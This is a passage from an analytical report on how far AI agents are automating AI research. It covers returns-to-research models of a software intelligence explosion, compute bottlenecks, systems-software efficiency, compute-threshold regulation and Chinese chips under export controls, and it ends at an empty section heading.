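Finding a new method is still much harder for AI agents than adjusting an existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Using thousands of dollars of GPU time, the best agents achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The test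 covered only one technique, and the percentage may be quite different for others. But the result fits the general pattern that agents do best when a short test can score each small step.

### How much AI speeds up development as a whole

AI writes most new code at the leading companies. The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Google DeepMind, AI completed 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported 80% to 90%, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026).

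People still guided most of that work. Only 11.9% of Google DeepMind's requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts. These percentages count changes rather than hours, and a change that once took a week may now take three instructions and an afternoon, so people didn't necessarily do 88% of the work.

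Like faster training, faster coding shortens only its own part of a project, and some of the extra code has little value. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* argues that testing and review have become the constraints. It also cites Anthropic's finding that 27% of AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. In research, some of that work could be useful experiments that nobody had time for, but the extra work makes the amount of code a poor measure of progress.

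Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 480 GPUs running all day. If chips are scarce, the agents are worth using only if they produce more than experiments on those GPUs would have.

The companies' statements about the overall effect seem to conflict. Google concluded in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

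Yet in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug the next models. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, as Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had similarly said in September that progress had sped up since the summer partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors, as 凤凰网 reported in *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026).

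These claims can be partly reconciled. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. A lab can release several versions of one generation quickly without the frontier advancing faster. AI could be a major contributor to progress without accelerating it, if each new gain takes more work than the last. In systems software, for example, AI may now be doing much of the work that keeps MFU steady on new chips.

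A company has reason to avoid declaring a dangerous capability in a safety report, and its chief has reason to make recent products sound impressive, so neither statement is neutral evidence. The October conclusion deserves more weight because Google checked it against a measured trend, but that comparison could easily miss gains from systems software. If AI-written code made frontier training 10% faster over a year, the benefit would equal about 24 days of growth in training compute, which would be hard to see in an index of capabilities.

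A more direct test would be to train the same model on the same chips with and without the AI-written code, much as Patel and Nishball compared a year of NVIDIA's updates. Google's 1% figure is close to such a measurement, but it covers one kernel in 2025, before agents wrote most of the company's code.

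## Could software progress alone make AI progress accelerate sharply?

As AI systems do more of the research, better software lets a developer run a larger research workforce on the same chips, and that workforce can improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop made each improvement arrive sooner than the last while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. "Software" here includes algorithms, data and training methods as well as the systems software that runs a model.

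The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If doubling times keep shrinking at that rate, they total less than 8 months however many doublings there are, so progress in the model becomes infinite within 8 months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far away they are.

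### The returns to research

The standard model replaces the papers with one number, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

For efficiency to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the amount of research done per month is proportional to efficiency, so it doubles with each doubling of efficiency. Dividing the growth in required work by the growth in the workforce gives:

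length of a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the previous doubling

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | 1.35 | 1 | 0.89 |
| First five doublings, in days | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 30 each | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 |
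| Days until efficiency is 32 times as high | 296 | 150 | 121 |

Slowing progress can still be fast. With r = 0.7, efficiency grows 32-fold in under ten months, which Forethought considers roughly equal to a year of current growth in frontier AI capacity from hardware and software together. This growth would also happen when AI systems could already do all AI research.

If r is slightly above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first. The pace of doubling is proportional to efficiency^(1 − 1/r). At r = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, so the pace increases tenfold only after efficiency has grown a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. At r = 1.9, the same speedup takes a gain of about 130-fold, or seven doublings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that with r in this range and no other bottlenecks, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year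 of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. At the lower end of the range, a tenfold increase would require an enormous amount of undiscovered improvement, so the speedup depends on how far efficiency is from its limits as well as on r.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues.

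| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language model inference | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None | 1–4 |

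Only one single-field range lies entirely above 1. Small errors in the inputs also have large effects because the central values are so close to that threshold.

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its best guess from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The size of this adjustment is a judgement, and the new range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

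### When AI can do only part of the research

The standard model starts from full automation, whereas Tadepalli lets AI take over research tasks gradually and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute can do on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

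The size of the human bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At zero, extra work on one task is useless without matching work on the others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model. At that value, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most sixfold. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold.

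Tadepalli measures capability by the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and estimates capability returns at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), probably well above the required level. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but that figure reflects the spread of the published inputs and is not the probability of an explosion.

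*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which the paper considers an overestimate. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, so the gain averaged at most about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. However, the paper also expects the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value.

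### What systems software can add to the loop

Raising model FLOP utilisation (MFU) from 40% to 100% would multiply useful compute by 2.5, a one-time gain of 1.3 doublings. If power and heat limit an H100 to about 74% of its peak, as NVIDIA's tests suggest, the gain is 1.85-fold, less than one doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses kernels as its example of an improvement with a low ceiling, since a kernel that already runs at 50% of peak can at most double in speed.

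A limited gain can change when an explosion happens, but not whether it does. Suppose better systems software lets the same chips run 2.5 times as many AI researchers and experiments. Every later doubling of efficiency then takes 40% as long as it otherwise would. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that would have taken 30 days, progress in the model becomes infinite in less than four months instead of about nine. With r = 0.7, progress still slows down, and after about three more doublings it is back to its pace before the systems gain.

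The extra researchers would come from more efficient inference. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack, perfect software could generate at most 60% more tokens on the same chips, which would allow 60% more copies. This use of compute is growing quickly at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

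Experiments could gain more than final training runs because they often run at a lower MFU. NVIDIA's research jobs average 25%, and perfect software would make an experiment at that level up to four times as fast.

AI agents are good at writing and testing kernels, which could cause a burst of progress that soon ends. If two processes each use half of a developer's compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls only by about half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. It cites a test published by METR in July 2026 in which agents worked on the nanoGPT speedrun. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Improvements made by humans cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% of speed-up, but showed less sign of levelling off.

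If software progress alone made AI progress accelerate sharply, new model designs would appear rapidly and would need new kernels just as fast. Without those kernels, slow execution could cancel part of each algorithmic gain. Fixed hardware would make the kernel work easier in one respect, because engineers would no longer have to rewrite their code for new generations of chips.

### Systems gains inside the estimates of r

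Some estimates of r may be too high for a long-run forecast because they include gains from systems software. Tadepalli bases the efficiency figure mainly on the 3.2-fold annual fall in inference prices that Gundlach and colleagues found after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That fall includes gains from serving engines, which can improve efficiency only up to a limit.

If serving software accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the price fall, as the MLPerf result for H100s would suggest, the estimate of r from price data alone would drop from 1.36 to 0.89 once the systems gains ran out. One benchmark cannot establish the size of this correction, but a correction this large would move the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

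Forethought suggests an adjustment in the opposite direction, because faster ways of running a model, such as narrower number formats, multiply the gains from better training. Together with fine-tuning and tools built around a model, they might raise r by up to a factor of two. Narrower formats can have this effect only for a limited time, because there are only so many bits to remove. They can make the first few doublings faster, but r describes what happens when research effort keeps doubling.

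### Smaller numbers and sparser models

Moving from BF16 to FP4 quadruples peak speed on a GB200, which is two doublings. Going from 4 bits to 1 would add at most two more doublings if both arithmetic and memory traffic shrank in proportion. Chips without circuits for formats this narrow would only reduce memory traffic. Actual training speed would rise by less than peak speed.

Together, the limits on MFU and number formats would allow a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, for a developer that went from 40% of a GB200's BF16 peak to 100% of its FP4 peak. Making progress ten times faster takes about 20 doublings at r = 1.2, so this unattainable best case would provide only a sixth of them. At r = 1.9, it would provide almost half of the seven doublings needed. Frontier developers have already used part of this gain by training in 8 bits.

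Sparser models could extend the limit further, because they reduce the arithmetic itself. Beam, for example, does about a twenty-first of the arithmetic of a dense model with the same number of parameters. The saving is smaller when comparing models of equal quality, at 7-fold and 20-fold in the two studies Forethought cites.

On a fixed set of chips, though, memory eventually limits sparsity. If a developer uses fewer parameters for each token and adds more experts to preserve quality, the chips have to store more parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, doubling Beam's parameter count would raise its training memory from 8 terabytes to 16. Each expert would also process fewer tokens, so the chips would spend more time moving data for each FLOP. Better parallelism and narrower formats can delay these problems, but there is no simple formula for how much, because nobody knows how sparse a model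 can become without losing quality.

### Would experiments become the bottleneck?

Even a huge number of AI researchers would need compute to test their ideas. Forethought argues that software progress eases this constraint, because more efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. If better algorithms allowed a laptop to train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run, stop unpromising runs early and analyse the results more thoroughly.

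Researchers might also need fewer large experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompts, fine-tuning and tools already needs relatively little compute.

This argument depends on experiments staying the same size. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its best model, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of that model's training by the same factor. Faster kernels have the same effect. Suppose a developer divides its compute equally between experiments and its final run, so it can run one full-scale experiment. If its software becomes twice as fast and it uses the gain to double the size of the final run, it can still run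 only one experiment at full scale. If it keeps the final run the same size, it can run two.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most important ideas need large experiments. His team at the University of Chicago classified improvements by whether they help at small scale, then tested several on a model with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, FlashAttention and a better way of representing word order together gave a gain equal to 3.5 times the compute. The Transformer, which the team classed as dependent on large compute, gave a gain equal to 10 to 50 times the compute. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

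Small tests can miss an idea's value. Multi-query attention reduces the memory that attention needs, which hardly mattered for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019 but became important as models and their memory needs grew. Its benefit came mainly from using the hardware better, so some systems-related ideas need large-scale tests too.

FlashAttention is at the other extreme. It produces the same result as ordinary attention, so its part of the 3.5-fold gain can only come from faster execution. It worked even on Josephson's small model. An automated researcher could therefore find and test many systems improvements with little compute, but these have the least room to grow, and improvements with more room tend to need more compute to test.

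Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, has replied that algorithmic progress did not slow when frontier runs became so expensive that few developers could afford experiments at that scale. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than frontier researchers had a few years ago. Those chips would remain available if the stock of hardware stopped growing. Josephson's objection is therefore strongest for ideas that show their value only at scales developers cannot yet reach.

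### Did past progress depend on larger training runs?

Anson Ho makes a related argument in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. Estimates of r attribute all past progress to research effort, including the part that came from using scale-dependent improvements in larger training runs. If training compute were fixed, the same effort would produce less progress.

Ho also thinks software has improved about tenfold a year, faster than the threefold rate behind many estimates of r. He says this would raise r several-fold, but in the standard model r is proportional to the logarithm of the annual gain, so moving from threefold to tenfold only about doubles it. The net effect of his two corrections is unclear. Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks, and puts the chance of something as extreme as 100,000-fold software progress in a year at roughly 15%. He leaves open whether better data, such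 as new environments for reinforcement learning, could avoid the problem.

Forethought calculates how much slower progress would have looked without larger training runs. As frontier runs grew, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was about 21,400-fold, a doubling every 7 months. For runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it was 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Applying that slowdown to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would lower r from 1.89 to about 1.0. The true correction could be larger, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

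One of the four efficiency estimates Tadepalli uses is even more pessimistic. It counts only improvements whose value does not depend on scale, and by that measure efficiency grows about 9% a year. With that figure alone, r would be about 0.1, and progress would slow almost immediately.

Scale dependence can also make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that each increase in compute may make new algorithms useful. If hardware stopped growing after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many ideas that would not have worked at 10²⁷. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how many improvements remained.

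Researchers may also have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected runs to grow. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a developer with fixed compute would look for different improvements, as university groups with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but developers who want cheaper models have long had a reason to look for algorithms that do not depend on scale, and the known gains from these are comparatively small.

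### Can research labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle part of this debate with 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They studied how the companies changed their mix of staff and research compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress however many AI researchers a company runs.

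Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers:

| Research input besides labour | Estimated elasticity | What an explosion would require |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | r above 1 |
| Number of experiments near frontier scale | −0.10, not distinguishable from 0 | Algorithms that improve ever faster with the same research effort |

The requirement in the last row is very hard to meet. If it were met, a fixed number of human researchers could already have started an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

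The difference arises because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while frontier runs grew so much that the price of an experiment near frontier scale rose faster than wages. Companies bought more compute per employee over the same period, which looks like replacing labour with compute if the input is measured in FLOP, but not if it is measured in frontier-scale experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Most importantly, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption effectively holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs use only a minority of R&D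 compute, which also suggests that the ratio is wrong for recent years.

If a new kernel doubled the speed of some teams' experiments but not others', a company could compare how much each group's progress sped up. This would show the value of extra experiments at current scales, but not what would happen with a million AI researchers.

### The time needed for training

Even with plenty of compute, each new generation of AI researchers may have to wait for a long training run, and frontier runs can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new run of that length, the time per doubling could not shrink to days.

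Forethought expects developers to divide efficiency gains between better models and shorter runs. A 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for the model. Developers could also improve a finished model with fine-tuning and better tools. Systems software shortens runs directly. Raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 40% to its maximum of 100% would cut a 90-day run to 36 days, but further reductions would have to come from algorithms or from training smaller models.

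### What takeoff models include

Takeoff models, which forecast how fast AI would progress once it automates research, treat compute in very different ways.

| Model | Experiment compute | Systems gains |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | No separate input, but a lower r to allow for fixed hardware | Faster running is one reason to raise r |
| Whitfill and Wu | A separate input that may limit progress | No separate term |
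| Tadepalli | Left out | Partly included through inference prices |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | A separate input, combined with labour and inference when estimating the threshold | Kernels have a low ceiling and inference efficiency has its own feedback loop, but the estimated threshold includes neither |

According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, existing models make software progress depend on research effort, either alone or combined with experiment compute. He knows of none that explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. Tadepalli places the 2025 takeoff forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, among the models that reduce research to a single quantity. AI systems that are better than people at choosing which experiments to run also play an important role in that forecast. Better choices can reduce the number of experiments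 needed, so this assumption makes compute less of a constraint.

None of the models in the table estimates systems efficiency as a separate factor with a ceiling. A forecaster could add one fairly simply by calculating research compute as the number of chips times their peak speed and utilisation, letting AI improve utilisation up to a limit, and modelling algorithmic progress separately. This would have little effect on whether r is above 1 in the long run. It would matter more for the first months after automation, when speed could quickly double or triple and the temporary burst could be mistaken for the start of an explosion.

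## What does more efficient software do to rules based on compute?

Governments base some AI rules on compute because it is easier to count chips and arithmetic operations than to measure capability. Better software affects these rules differently depending on what they count.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. US export controls instead restrict sales of chips above a certain performance, and some researchers have proposed caps on how many chips a developer may own or use.

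| What the rule counts | Effect of higher MFU | Effect of better compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Same count, reached with fewer chips or in less time | More capability below the threshold |
| Number of chips | More useful FLOP from the permitted chips | More capability from the permitted chips |
| Performance of each chip | Weaker chips get closer to their peak | More capability from weaker chips |

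A developer training on 5,000 H100s without interruptions would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 69 days at an MFU of 34%. At 54%, the level that a year of NVIDIA's updates made possible for a GPT-3-sized model, it would take 43 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would fall from about $16.5 million to $10.4 million. The EU's rule would still apply to the model, so better systems software lets more developers afford to reach a FLOP threshold but doesn't help them avoid it. It can help them stay under a cap on chips, because 3,150 GPUs at the higher MFU do the work of 5,000 at the lower one.

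Compute efficiency is a bigger problem for FLOP thresholds. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and took between 3.3 and 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, depending on whether the count includes attention. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored higher than Meta's model on most benchmarks. A rule that treated 10²⁵ FLOP as a measure of capability would therefore have missed the stronger model.

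### Which operations count

The EU and California count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Moving from BF16 to FP8, like raising MFU, therefore lets a developer reach the threshold sooner but hardly changes the total number of operations. California's text covers "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's definition covers only floating-point ones. A literal reading of the EU's definition would leave out much of the arithmetic in a run that used 8-bit integers, though large training runs rarely use them.

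A regulator who estimates FLOP from hardware can be off by a factor of two if they assume the wrong number format. The estimate multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%, and an H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. Estimating from the model instead, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, avoids this problem but leaves out recomputation, which can add about a third to the arithmetic the chips perform.

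US export controls rate chips by total processing power, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it also supports a narrower number format. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either BF16 or FP8, more than three times the limit of 4,800 that the US set in 2022.

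Reinforcement learning compute is harder to count because most of it goes into generating rollouts, not updating the model. California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The EU's text includes activities meant to improve a model before release, with synthetic data generation as one example, so its total most naturally includes rollouts too.

Whether Beam exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could depend on whether generating rollouts counts as training compute. Its pretraining took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold. If the 10,500 chips used for reinforcement learning had the same peak speed as those used for pretraining, they could have performed at most 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four weeks. An average utilisation of only 12% would put total training compute above the threshold. Roughly four fifths of those chips only generated rollouts, so leaving out generation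 could keep the model below it. If generation counts, better serving software also raises the total, because the same chips produce more rollouts in the same time.

### How much research a cap would stop

A limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress as well as training, since researchers need compute to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For the paper that introduced each one, he added up the FLOP used in its experiments and, separately, the peak speed of the hardware.

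| Innovation | FLOP used in the experiments | Hardware, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW, an optimiser | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 |

About half of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s, which have a combined peak of about 7,900 trillion FLOP/s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for most such experiments.

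A cap on FLOP and a cap on hardware affect systems software differently. A quarter of the innovations needed very few FLOP, mainly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. ZeRO, for example, can be checked for correctness without training a large model, but testing it at scale took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would have blocked that work, though a FLOP cap would have allowed it. FlashAttention would have fit easily within the hardware cap. Hardware limits are therefore better at stopping work on parallelism, such as ZeRO, than work on kernels, such as FlashAttention.

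Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude innovations that companies kept secret and everything after pretraining. These omissions mean the figures understate how much compute developers used. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly or run their chips for longer, so some of the innovations counted as blocked might still have been developed.

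The FLOP needed per innovation also rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than negligible compute. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might then slow research, even though it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of the resources behind frontier models in 2025.

The most important limitation is that counting innovations weights them all equally. The Transformer would have been possible under both caps, since its inventors trained it on a single machine with eight GPUs. In their study of the origins of algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues credit the Transformer with more than half of the gain since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, even a strict cap might have allowed most of the progress researchers later made.

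### Inventing an algorithm and benefiting from it

Forethought views compute limits more favourably because it considers where developers use an algorithm rather than where they invent it. If an algorithm helps more in larger training runs, a developer limited to small runs may gain little from it even if they know about it. Forethought cites estimates that the Transformer needs about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 91 times less at the scale of the runs that introduced it.

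How quickly a fixed compute limit weakens depends on how fast software becomes more efficient. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its designers note that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they therefore argue for restricting algorithmic research too, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. At that rate, a run at the cap after five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the methods available when the cap was set. If efficiency at a fixed scale doubles only every 13 months, as in Forethought's calculation for small runs, the equivalent is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only gains that don't depend on scale continue, at about 9% a year, it is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cap hardly weakens.

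The lowest figure is probably too optimistic for a regulator. It covers only pretraining algorithms, but developers can also improve a capped model with better data, reinforcement learning or the output of a larger model. If someone outside the agreement trains that larger model, developers who obey the cap could use distillation to get part of the benefit of breaking it. Still, Forethought's argument considerably weakens the case for adding a ban on research to a cap on training.

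The same argument is also a problem for the opposite policy, which would let training runs grow while holding back algorithms. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Forethought discusses, the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. But larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. A badly implemented Transformer that is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, is still obviously better, and researchers would find it hard to overlook such ideas for long.

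Barnett and Forethought can both be right on this point, because export controls or a cap on compute may not stop researchers from finding a better algorithm but may still deny them most of its benefit. In that case, systems software that makes more compute usable enlarges the run and may also increase the gain from the algorithms used in it.

### How efficiency spreads capabilities

Below a fixed threshold, capability grows as long as efficiency does. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will also get closer to the frontier. Their model compares a developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Loss follows the equation:

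loss = 1,070 × compute^−0.155 + 1.7

Both developers' losses approach the floor of 1.7, so extra spending eventually lowers them very little. With these numbers, the leader's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its rival.

The model assumes that small and large runs gain equally from new algorithms. If the gains grow with scale, the small developer improves more slowly and the gap lasts longer. A small difference in loss may also matter a great deal in a contest, such as between an attacker and a defender. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could break the pattern, because they teach models things that ordinary human text doesn't contain. In their data on real models, the benchmark gap between the best models and those within a fixed price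 range has shrunk, but a comparison by model size is inconclusive.

A regulator may care about an absolute level of capability, such as the ability to give useful help with a dangerous task, even if the frontier stays far ahead of it. Over time, more developers will reach any such level using less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### DeepSeek and the H800

Export controls have tested how far software can make up for restricted hardware. In October 2022, the US restricted exports of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded by offering Chinese customers the H800, which kept the H100's speed in AI arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

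DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and designed both the model and the software around these links. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the most communication. They placed the experts on eight servers but let each token use experts on at most four of them. A token crossed the slower network once for each of those servers, and the links inside the server then passed it on to the right chips. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could have been on eight different servers, and the token would have crossed the network up to eight times.

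DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and arranged the pipeline so that these units moved tokens while the others computed. Its H800s trained the model slightly faster than H100s did in NVIDIA's later test. For this model, the restriction on links had almost no lasting effect on training speed, though working around it took engineering time and limited some of DeepSeek's design choices.

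In October 2023 the US dropped its link-speed test and barred the H800. This was a sensible correction because software can often overlap slow communication with arithmetic, but it can't make a chip exceed its peak speed. Limits on arithmetic and on the number of chips are much harder to engineer around. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China trailed the United States in AI by 6 to 18 months, mainly because of limited computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

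### What held back Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can also buy Ascend accelerators from Huawei, whose software platform, CANN, is the counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and lists it as the second main obstacle after manufacturing. DeepSeek once tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. No run finished, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's chips, according to a longer Epoch AI report on Huawei.

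*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a more recent paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows how much performance poor software can waste. It describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. With the available open-source recipe, MFU was 11.67%. Communication took up 52% of the chips' measured working time, and the kernels for the model's sparse attention left most of the chips' arithmetic units idle. Better parallelism, new kernels (some tuned by an AI agent) and less waiting for the host processors raised MFU to 34.22%.

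That 2.9-fold gain on unchanged chips is larger than the doubling Huawei plans for each of its next two chip generations. But the project started from an already trained model, so it doesn't show that a developer could pretrain a frontier model on Ascend without long interruptions.

Observers disagreed about the state of Huawei's software in autumn 2026. Epoch AI judged in September that CANN was still years behind CUDA. A month later, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". In the meantime, DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of several of its libraries, including those for matrix multiplication and for sending tokens to experts. The disagreement is partly about different uses of the software, since a few excellent kernels can serve DeepSeek's models well while a researcher with an unusual design still runs into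 bugs and missing documentation.

### DeepSeek's inference code for Ascend

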